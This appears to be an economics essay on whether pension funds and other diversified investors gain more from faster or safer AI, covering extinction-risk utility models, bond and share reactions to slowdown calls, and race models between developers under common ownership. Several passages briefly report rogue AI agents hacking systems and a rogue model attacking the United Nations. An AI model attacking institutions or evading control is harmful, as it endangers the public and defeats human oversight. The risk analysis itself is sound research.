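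No pension fund would give up 90% of its assets to remove a 1% risk. The formula assumes that the owner has nothing else to live on, but a pension fund's members may have homes, wages and state pensions. The formula also makes less sense for extinction than for a collapse that people survive, because it measures how badly off the owner would be afterwards. Chen similarly argues that it is cleaner to treat consumption after extinction as undefined than as zero. So the table gives owners a strong reason to prevent a collapse, but a weaker one to care about the difference between a collapse and the end of humanity.

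*Financing Our Final Hour*, a chapter by Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, including Quigley (2024), proposes universal ownership as one reason for investors to prevent catastrophes ranging from the death of at least a tenth of humanity to extinction. It also gives a reason beyond the portfolio, which is that many universities, churches and endowments are supposed to last forever, and Norway's fund says that it builds wealth "for future generations". An institution with such a purpose has failed if there are no future generations, whatever its shares were worth.

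The chapter doesn't assume that investors will live up to these purposes, and notes that most of the money flowing into Norway's fund comes from oil and gas. Kemp and colleagues admit that the case from universal ownership is still unclear in practice. Their most general argument is that it is wrong to profit from endangering huge numbers of people. This argument counts lives whose loss wouldn't show up in a portfolio, but it no longer depends on owning the whole market, since an investor with shares in a single AI developer would have the same duty.

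They rate investors' leverage over advanced AI as "medium". An investor campaign works best against an obvious villain, and they think AI lacks one because the companies that build risky systems also do leading safety research. They suggest that investors and developers first agree on guidelines, such as disclosing contracts in areas of concern. Investors would then put more pressure on companies that reject or break the guidelines.

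### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

All of these calculations need a probability of AI catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. Each published figure reflects a personal judgement about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control.

When estimates of the risk conflict, a high one can matter even if it is probably wrong. Suppose one adviser tells a trustee that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, another says it is 0.01%, and the trustee thinks the second is nine times as likely to be right. The weighted average is still about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the first adviser's estimate. The trustee could therefore spend a lot of members' money because of one contested opinion. But ignoring that opinion would require near certainty that it is wrong, which is also hard to defend.

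In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the deeper problem is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, so there is no complete set of outcomes to assign probabilities to. Regulators assessing a new medicine, by contrast, know roughly what can go wrong and have to find out how often it does. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen.

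They propose to borrow a method from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday morning. No such attack has ever happened, but the detail let insurers check which buildings and workers they covered. For AI, one team would write scenarios as specific as this and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. They would repeat the exercise regularly. In the simplest version of the model:

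expected yearly loss = expected number of disasters per year × average loss per disaster

If underwriters expected the $500 billion loss from the cyberattack once every 50 years, for example, such attacks would cost listed companies an average of $10 billion a year. A disaster that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, so an estimate based only on past events will tend to be too low. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to correct some of this underestimate. They think it could also reduce exaggerated fears, because some frightening stories look much less plausible once somebody has to spell out each step.

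A universal owner could pay underwriters to model AI disaster scenarios and then run those scenarios against its own holdings. This would give its trustees something better than a guess about losses from cyberattacks and other disasters that damage property or interrupt business. Underwriters could tell them much less about extinction, because no one would be left to file a claim, or about a slow loss of human influence in which most insured companies make record profits.

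## Whether diversified investors gain more from faster AI or from safer AI

A universal owner has to weigh the losses from an AI catastrophe against what it would gain if AI advanced quickly and nothing went badly wrong. Those gains could be very large, and many would come from companies that don't build AI.

### The case for speed

At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla made up about a third of the S&P 500 and roughly a fifth of the main world share indices. Without Apple and Tesla, which mostly sell phones and cars, the group still made up about a quarter of the S&P 500. The value of an index fund therefore depends heavily on AI.

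The other companies in the index could gain too, by using AI to produce more at lower cost. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from the shareholder campaign group Majority Action, cites a survey of 800 institutional investors who manage more than $17 trillion. Of these, 96% said they were actively investing in AI-related opportunities, and 75% believed AI would bring a "profound increase in economic productivity" within a decade. This suggests that they would expect a slowdown to cost them money, though it does not mean they would choose speed over safety.

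Shareholders could also gain at the expense of workers. Suppose a company has $100 of revenue, pays $30 in wages and makes $10 in profit. It uses AI to cut its wage bill by a fifth, which saves $6, and pays half of that to its AI supplier. Its profit rises by 30%, to $13, and the supplier receives the other $3. An investor who owns both companies gets a share of both gains. Shareholders may not keep all of the saving, because competition might later force the company to pass it on to customers. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a household's share of the income from automated labour depends on how wealthy it was when the technology arrived. An institution that already owns a share of the whole market would start in a strong position.

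Together, these effects can make faster AI look very attractive. If AI-linked companies are a third of a portfolio and faster progress makes them worth 30% more, the portfolio gains 10%. If it also makes the other holdings worth 15% more, that adds another 10%.

Investing less in AI has also been costly. CPP Investments, which manages about C$793 billion for Canada's national pension plan, is less heavily invested in AI companies than the US market is. Its chief executive, John Graham, called this position "super painful" while AI shares kept rising, according to JBizNews' *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising* (2026). He said CPP held less because the market had become too concentrated in a few expensive companies, and he didn't mention catastrophe. CPP also invests in the power systems and data centres behind the AI boom, so it would probably lose money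 in a slowdown.

But not every company gains when AI improves. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines share prices around news of what AI agents could do. After one such event in February 2026, shares fell most at companies whose revenue depended on work that AI threatened to speed up. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that companies whose shares tend to move with AI stocks outperformed those whose shares don't by about 1.1 percentage points over the three trading days around a major release from a frontier developer. A hedge fund could profit from that gap by buying the first group and betting against the second, but a universal owner holds both and gains only if the whole market rises.

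### The case for safety

An owner who fears a crash in AI shares can sell some of them, as CPP has in effect done. Selling gives almost no protection against an AI system that shuts down banks and power networks, because the damage would also hit whatever the owner bought instead. Insurance and financial hedges are similarly weak in an extreme disaster because they pay out only if their seller survives. Pension Policy International's *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI's Systemic Risks* notes that the state of the whole economy determines most of a pension fund's returns.

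Pension funds also have long horizons. A teacher who joins a fund at 25 may still be drawing a pension at 90, so a disaster next year could cost that teacher about 65 years of returns. If AI's benefits arrive a few years late, the teacher would still receive most of them. A member who is already 85 might reasonably be less willing to wait, because they may not live to receive delayed benefits.

Most members also have wages to lose. Suppose a 40-year-old has $200,000 in pension savings and future wages worth $800,000 today. If faster AI raises the value of the savings by 20%, the member gains $40,000. A 5% fall in future wages would cancel that gain. If the fund promises a fixed pension, the member might not receive the $40,000 directly, although lower contributions could pass some of it on. A retired member has no wages at stake, so two funds with identical portfolios could have members with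 opposite interests.

Chen suggests that investors may already be buying AI shares as partial insurance against losing their wages. In the model, a 1% yearly chance of a sudden advance that displaces workers makes AI shares trade at roughly twice the price of other shares, relative to dividends. If demand for this insurance explains even part of AI shares' high price, some of what a pension fund earns on them only makes up for wages that its members lose.

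The model also implies that people who cannot fully insure themselves may prefer to block AI even when its expected effect on society is good. Chen warns that this result is wrong as stated and holds only without extinction risk, so it supports caution about lost jobs but has little bearing on human extinction. Governments could compensate the losers instead of slowing AI. Chen's model implies that if output grew explosively, they could afford even very wasteful transfers.

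### How much risk the gain is worth

Suppose that going faster raises the value of a portfolio by a fraction g if all goes well, but adds a probability p of losing everything. Call the portfolio's value 1 if the owner chooses the slower path. On the faster path it is worth 1 + g with probability 1 − p, and nothing otherwise. An owner who cares only about the average outcome is called risk-neutral, and prefers speed if:

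(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, which means p < g ÷ (1 + g)

A risk-neutral universal owner would accept up to a 16.7% chance of ruin (0.2 ÷ 1.2) for a 20% gain in the portfolio. For small gains, the limit is almost the same as the gain, so the owner would accept about 0.1 percentage points of extra risk for a change that adds 0.1% to the portfolio.

Few trustees would accept a one-in-six chance of ruin, since losing everything hurts more than a 20% gain helps. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. It corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 1. An owner with this utility would refuse any chance of a total loss, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. So take a loss of 90% instead. The owner now prefers speed if:

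(1 − p) × ln(1.2) + p × ln(0.1) > 0

The logarithms are about 0.182 and −2.303, so the limit is 0.182 ÷ (0.182 + 2.303), or 7.3%. The limit depends heavily on both the size of the loss and the owner's attitude to risk:

| Loss if things go wrong | Risk-neutral owner | Logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.6% | 20.8% | 9.2% |
| 90% | 18.2% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

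All of these limits are for a 20% gain. With a 90% loss, the risk-neutral owner accepts about 60 times as much risk as the owner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3. Two trustees who agree completely about AI could still vote differently if one is more risk-averse.

The rule ignores the chance that slower AI also ends badly. If the slower path carries a 10% chance of ruin, the most extra risk a risk-neutral investor would accept falls from 16.7% to 15%. The rule also leaves out members' wages and homes, as well as harm that doesn't affect portfolios. Finally, it assumes that choosing the slower path means never getting the gain, though most safety proposals would only delay it.

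### When the loss is human life

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks the similar question of when society as a whole should accept some risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth. His 2023 working paper of the same name sets out the calculations.

In the simplest version of Jones's model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so society should keep using AI. As people grow richer, they value their lives more highly, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

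With logarithmic utility, people reach that point only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%, and with a coefficient of 3, after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss is 12% and society should not start. Jones acknowledges that both yearly risk figures are made up.

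A second version treats extinction as a single risk that society takes when it adopts the technology. The table gives the largest risk worth taking:

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

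When the coefficient is above 1, the satisfaction that consumption can bring is limited. Even infinite wealth is then not much better than rapid growth, and neither justifies much risk. Longer lives can justify more risk because they directly offset the risk of death. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and many people might accept the danger in exchange.

In Jones's model, a person with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, yet under the portfolio formula the same person would accept no chance of losing a whole portfolio. The limits differ because the portfolio formula assumes that someone who loses everything survives with nothing, which counts as infinitely bad. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero, which makes extinction a very large but finite loss. A trustee therefore shouldn't use Jones's 33% as a guide to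 investment risk.

Jones's strongest argument for taking risks, that AI could help people live much longer, would also look strange to many pension funds. A fund that has promised its members an income for life would owe them far more if they lived to 200, so it could go bankrupt even though the members might welcome the extra years.

Members' own lives give trustees a stronger reason for caution than the portfolio does. Jones cites a value of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each member. For the 346,000 members of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, that would be about $3.5 billion, although many are older and might value the cut less. The same cut saves the fund an expected C$280 million in assets, less than a tenth as much.

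Later work mostly supports the split between logarithmic utility and more cautious preferences. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, people should accept far more risk, and more still if growth is faster. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends heavily on this coefficient, which economists cannot measure precisely.

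### What interest rates and share prices reveal

If investors had already weighed AI's promise against its dangers, their conclusion might show up in market prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for it in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would have to offer higher rates in both cases. A simple version of the standard formula is:

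real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (risk aversion × growth)

With impatience of 1%, a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. It would be 31% if people expected growth of 30% a year, and 8% if they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and 30 years of inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates.

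In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Long-term rates have risen since, and the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached 5.38% in September 2026. But that figure includes expected inflation, which investors were worried about at the time.

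Even a clear jump in real interest rates would not settle whether owners should want faster AI, because hopes of rapid growth and fears of extinction both raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that the effect of growth on rates depends on the kind of growth. If AI leads to new products that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, they may save more to afford them, which would push rates down.

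Other models predict the opposite. In Maresca's 2025 paper, competition to own wealth before AI arrives helps raise one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. In a later Maresca model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

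Rates have in fact fallen around AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

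Under the standard formula, this could mean that each release lowered expected yearly growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points, or that it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or an economy so abundant that money stops mattering. It would be surprising if better models had made investors less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, such as AI shifting wealth to rich households that save more, or improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. They conclude that investors probably take transformative AI seriously, but that their data cannot show what investors expect it to do.

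Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future dividends, but it may also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them. In the simplest model, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and dividend growth. With a coefficient of 1, the two effects cancel and the price stays the same. With a coefficient of 2 and impatience of 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 9 times. A fund that kept its shares and collected the dividends would still end up richer. But faster growth needn't make a portfolio worth more today, though people who argue for speed usually assume it does.

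*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether investors demand extra return for bearing AI risk. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and measured how each company's shares responded to each type of news. Only one type carried a reliable premium, of about half a percentage point a month. It is labelled "misinformation", but the articles behind its peaks were mainly about AI laws and government policy. News about the safety and failure of AI systems did not form a usable series. Investors may well have ignored catastrophic risk over this period, but the method could also have missed a fear that rarely appeared in the newspaper or that affected all shares equally.

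### How prices moved when developers called for a slowdown

Over a weekend in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that developers should slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. Before markets reopened, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) forecast some losses in chip shares but no end to the AI boom. That Monday, the S&P 500 fell 0.48% and its technology sector fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Scott (2026), in *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*, reported that chip shares fell 5.9% in a single session.

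For a universal owner, the fall in the whole market matters much more than the fall in chip shares. If the slowdown call caused all of the 0.48% drop, a risk-neutral owner should have welcomed the call if it cut the chance of ruin by about half a percentage point more than investors had already assumed. The communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79% that day. Perhaps investors thought large developers would spend less on chips, though one day's trading can't show this.

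Other news was also moving prices. Oil rose above $105 a barrel after Saudi Arabia closed a pipeline, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Investors may also have learned about AI's dangers from the essay, in which case part of any fall was a reaction to the risk rather than to the proposed remedy. A binding agreement to slow down could also have a much larger effect than a call for one.

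Two weeks later, shares fell on the day news broke of a rogue OpenAI model attacking the United Nations. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) linked the fall to both fear of AI and the war between the United States and Iran. Nobody can tell from the closing prices how much each contributed.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They were up more than 15% by the close, according to a Chinese financial news report (金融界, 2026, *AI竞速"踩刹车"！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声*).

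Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, and investors expected it to announce a result in cryptography. They may have been responding to the company's capabilities rather than its caution, so the rise doesn't clearly support universal owner theory. It does suggest that a short delay didn't frighten them much.

### Safety that costs little speed, and delay

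Whether a universal owner should favour a safety measure depends on its cost. Some measures barely slow a developer down, such as protecting a model from theft or letting outsiders test it while other work continues. If such a measure takes 2% off the value of a developer that makes up 5% of the portfolio, the portfolio loses 0.1%. A risk-neutral owner should support the measure if it cuts the chance of losing the whole portfolio by more than about 0.1 percentage points, and a risk-averse owner should accept an even smaller reduction. Even an owner who expects large profits from AI could therefore vote for it.

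These measures take skilled people's time away from building models. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. But its other staff can keep building models.

Delay costs more, though much less than giving up AI altogether. Suppose AI's future benefits are worth an extra 20% of the portfolio today, and the owner discounts later gains at 7% a year. If the whole industry waits, the benefits arrive later and are worth less. A delay of t years is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of total loss by more than:

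0.2 × (1 − 1.07⁻ᵗ) ÷ 1.2

| Length of delay | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.13 |
| One year | 1.1 |
| Five years | 4.8 |
| Forever | 16.7 |

A risk-neutral owner who would reject a permanent ban could therefore still support a delay of a year or two. An owner who thinks AI carries a 10% chance of ruin should accept a one-year delay if it removes just over a tenth of that danger. An owner who puts the chance at 0.5% should refuse the delay even if it would remove all of the danger.

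Delay could cost more than this. The table assumes that the benefits will be the same size when they arrive, but a sudden halt could leave expensive data centres idle and their owners unable to repay their debts. The Australian pension fund Aware Super has warned of "orange lights" in AI financing, where companies indirectly fund demand for one another's services. An investor worried about this might prefer a gradual slowdown that companies could plan for.

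Delay is also worthwhile only if it gives researchers time to lower the risk. Jones suggests that society might do best to wait until they can't lower it any further, and then decide whether to use the technology. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an online post, extends Jones's model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 showed that some pause is worthwhile in cases the original calculation had missed.

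Safety measures that slow AI development only slightly may also leave most of the danger in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a common limit on pace cuts it to 4.1%. The starting figure is deliberately high, and a different model could favour the measures that slow development less. But if Gan is even roughly right about the difference, an owner who supports only those measures would give up most of the available protection.

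## What shared ownership could do to a race between AI developers

In Gan's model, a limit on pace that applies to every developer protects people much better than extra safety spending, because no developer can then get ahead by going faster. An investor who owns part of every developer gains little when one overtakes another. If such an investor could influence them all, shared ownership might slow the race without a law or an agreement between the companies.

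### Why each developer goes faster than all would choose

Gan models three developers during a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to devote to making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. The danger comes partly from running a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A slower developer therefore reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, though it also spends longer at that level.

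The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't occurred already. H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. One more month of delay lowers H by an amount Gan calls the "value of a month", or V. If V is 2%, a month's delay lowers H by 0.02.

Delay also costs a developer money. Its profits arrive later, which lowers their value by r, or 0.25% a month, and it becomes less likely to win the prize, which is the extra profit that goes to the market leader. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much speed matters. In the main example κ is 0.075, so a developer that is a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. The prize is a fraction π of the industry's final value, and Gan sets π at one half.

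Suppose one of N equal developers considers a month's delay. It creates only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N. It accepts the delay if:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule delays all three, the hazard falls by the full V and each developer is as likely to win the prize as before. The rule is worthwhile for them if V ≥ r, where r is only 0.25%. So if a month's delay would lower H by 0.04, no developer would wait alone, even though all three would gain by waiting together.

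### Where the numbers come from

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures come from a scenario, not data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe in a worked example published in August 2026. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a pace if the other assumptions are right, but it can't show that competition causes the current pace.

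The results change a lot if the danger is smaller. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, racing developers accept a month's delay once V reaches 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the 50% share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance at 5% to 10%, although those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

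The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Ending the contest first, by making the prize independent of speed, closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each developer already has to count all the hazard that its own research creates, ending the contest closes only a further 39% of the gap. Shared ownership would weaken both causes at once, so the size of the gap matters more to a universal owner than how much each cause contributes.

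### Adding a common owner

Gan doesn't consider who owns the developers. The extension below, which is not Gan's, assumes that each developer values a dollar of a rival's profit λ times as much as a dollar of its own. If λ is 0, developers race as before, and if λ is 1, they care about rivals' profits as much as their own.

Start with equal developers, and let one of them delay by a month.

1. **Lower hazard.** The industry's hazard falls by V/N. This benefits the developer and also its N − 1 rivals, whose benefit counts at λ. The total benefit is (V/N) × [1 + λ(N − 1)].

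2. **Later profits.** The developer loses r. Its rivals' profits arrive when they would have arrived anyway.

3. **Worse odds of the prize.** The developer loses κ(N − 1)π/N. Its rivals gain the same amount between them, so the net loss is κ(N − 1)π(1 − λ)/N.

The developer accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying by N and rearranging gives:

V ≥ [Nr + κ(N − 1)π(1 − λ)] ÷ [1 + λ(N − 1)]

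With three developers and λ = 0.5, this is (0.75% + 3.75%) ÷ 2, or 2.25%, compared with 8.25% when λ is 0. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a rough chance of catastrophe for each value of λ:

| λ | Smallest V at which a developer accepts delay | Rough chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 6.25% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 4.25% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.25% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6% |

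Even a small weight on rivals' profits helps in this model, but most of the benefit requires a large weight. The formula tests only small changes in speed, so a developer might still gain from a big change.

The weight λ that a developer puts on each rival's profits, relative to its own, depends on how concentrated the shared ownership is. Suppose one diversified investor owns half of every developer, a different founder owns the other half of each, and managers weigh each owner's total profits by that owner's votes. The founder has half the votes and half the shares, which puts a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the developer's own profits. The investor's stakes add another 0.25 to that weight and put 0.25 on each rival's profits. The developer's own profits therefore have a total weight of 0.5, and λ is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5.

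If ten investors each own 5% of every developer, instead of one owning half, together they add only 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025 to each weight, and λ falls to 0.025 ÷ 0.275, or 0.09. Diversified investors still own half of every developer, but the founders have most of the influence unless the investors vote as a group.

### What other race models imply

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has a close equivalent of λ. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity". A team that values a rival's success at λ therefore has an enmity of 1 − λ.

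If no team knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster with n teams is:

1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

Here μ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. With three teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% when e is 1, 33% when e is 0.5, and zero when e is a third or less. Shared ownership works even better in this model than in the extension of Gan's model, partly because teams lose nothing by finishing later and can make disaster impossible if they take enough care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally.

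Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about rivals restraining themselves. They model two companies that can change speed at any time and see what the other has done. Safety improves at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Danger arises only when the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard:

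- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, they might race or they might both keep pace with safety. Each outcome is stable once both expect it.
- Above (1 − g)α, they don't race forever, because even a company whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

In the lowest range, an owner of both companies who cared only about their profits would let them race too, because both earn more by racing. An owner who also counted losses at other companies might stop them from racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if the companies take any of society's losses into account.

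A common owner could help most in the middle range, where both companies would earn more by pacing but may be stuck racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced. The rival gains when the leader slows down, so a modest λ might be enough to lead it to do so. An owner that both companies trusted could also assure each that the other would slow down.

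The two models lead to opposite conclusions about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is, because a leader with a close rival is tempted to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to current developers, which release models repeatedly and can react to one another. It gives investors a reason to ask developers to disclose the capabilities of unreleased models.

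The value of shared ownership also depends on how much a developer gains by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that being first may bring no advantage, since companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, κ is small and developers have less reason to race, whoever owns them. They also list conditions that help companies cooperate, including large shared gains from cooperation and small losses for a company whose restraint others don't return. A common owner meets the second condition better than a founder does, because what one developer loses to another mostly stays in the owner's portfolio.

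### Where the argument could fail

The biggest doubt is whether λ is much above zero in practice. For it to be, managers would have to care about their shareholders' other investments, but boards usually pay them in shares of their own company. Economists also disagree about whether common ownership softens competition in other industries. The link is more direct where one developer owns part of another, as Google owns part of Anthropic, but even Google gains more when its own models win.

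Some developers will also lie outside the common portfolio. If only two of the three developers share owners, with λ at 0.5 between them and equal starting speeds, the same steps give those two a threshold of 4.25%. The third still refuses any delay with V below 8.25%. In Gan's main example, if one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. Chinese developers make this problem worse, since investors in American companies may own little of the leading ones. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

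A universal owner may also want AI to arrive early for the sake of its other companies. Suppose developers make up a fraction L of its portfolio and other companies make up O. Each month of delay costs the other companies a fraction b of their value, and a catastrophe would destroy a fraction d of it. If the owner controlled every developer, it would accept a month's delay when:

V ≥ (rL + bO) ÷ (L + dO)

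If L is 10%, O is 90% and b is 0.1%, a catastrophe that destroyed the other companies completely would put the threshold at about 0.12%, making the owner more patient than Gan's common rule. If a catastrophe destroyed only a tenth of their value, the threshold would rise to about 0.6%. Even then, the owner would want to race as hard as independent developers only if each month of delay cost its other companies about 1.7% of their value. The wish for early arrival is therefore a weaker objection than the other two, except in catastrophes that leave company profits intact, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

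For ordinary faults, shared ownership could even make AI less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that build products on one developer's AI model and lose money when it makes errors, such as giving a customer bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits with the developer, so an owner of the whole industry would want them to spend less. But the paper leaves out catastrophic risks, which would hurt a company's competitors too instead of sending them customers as an unreliable chatbot does.

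### Restraint in 2026

Developers showed in 2026 that they would sometimes slow down on their own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some training over worries about rogue AI agents. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei warned that commercial incentives could make AI's risks worse through a "race to the bottom". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, like Altman, backed the call, writing "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the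 tools for a slowdown.

One would expect these statements from companies that prefer a common slowdown but won't slow down much alone, but also from leading companies that want protection from newcomers, as some critics have warned. A common owner would probably profit in either case.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors are part of the problem, because so much of their money depends on rapid AI development. They cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. Those commitments would make a long slowdown expensive for Anthropic's shareholders.

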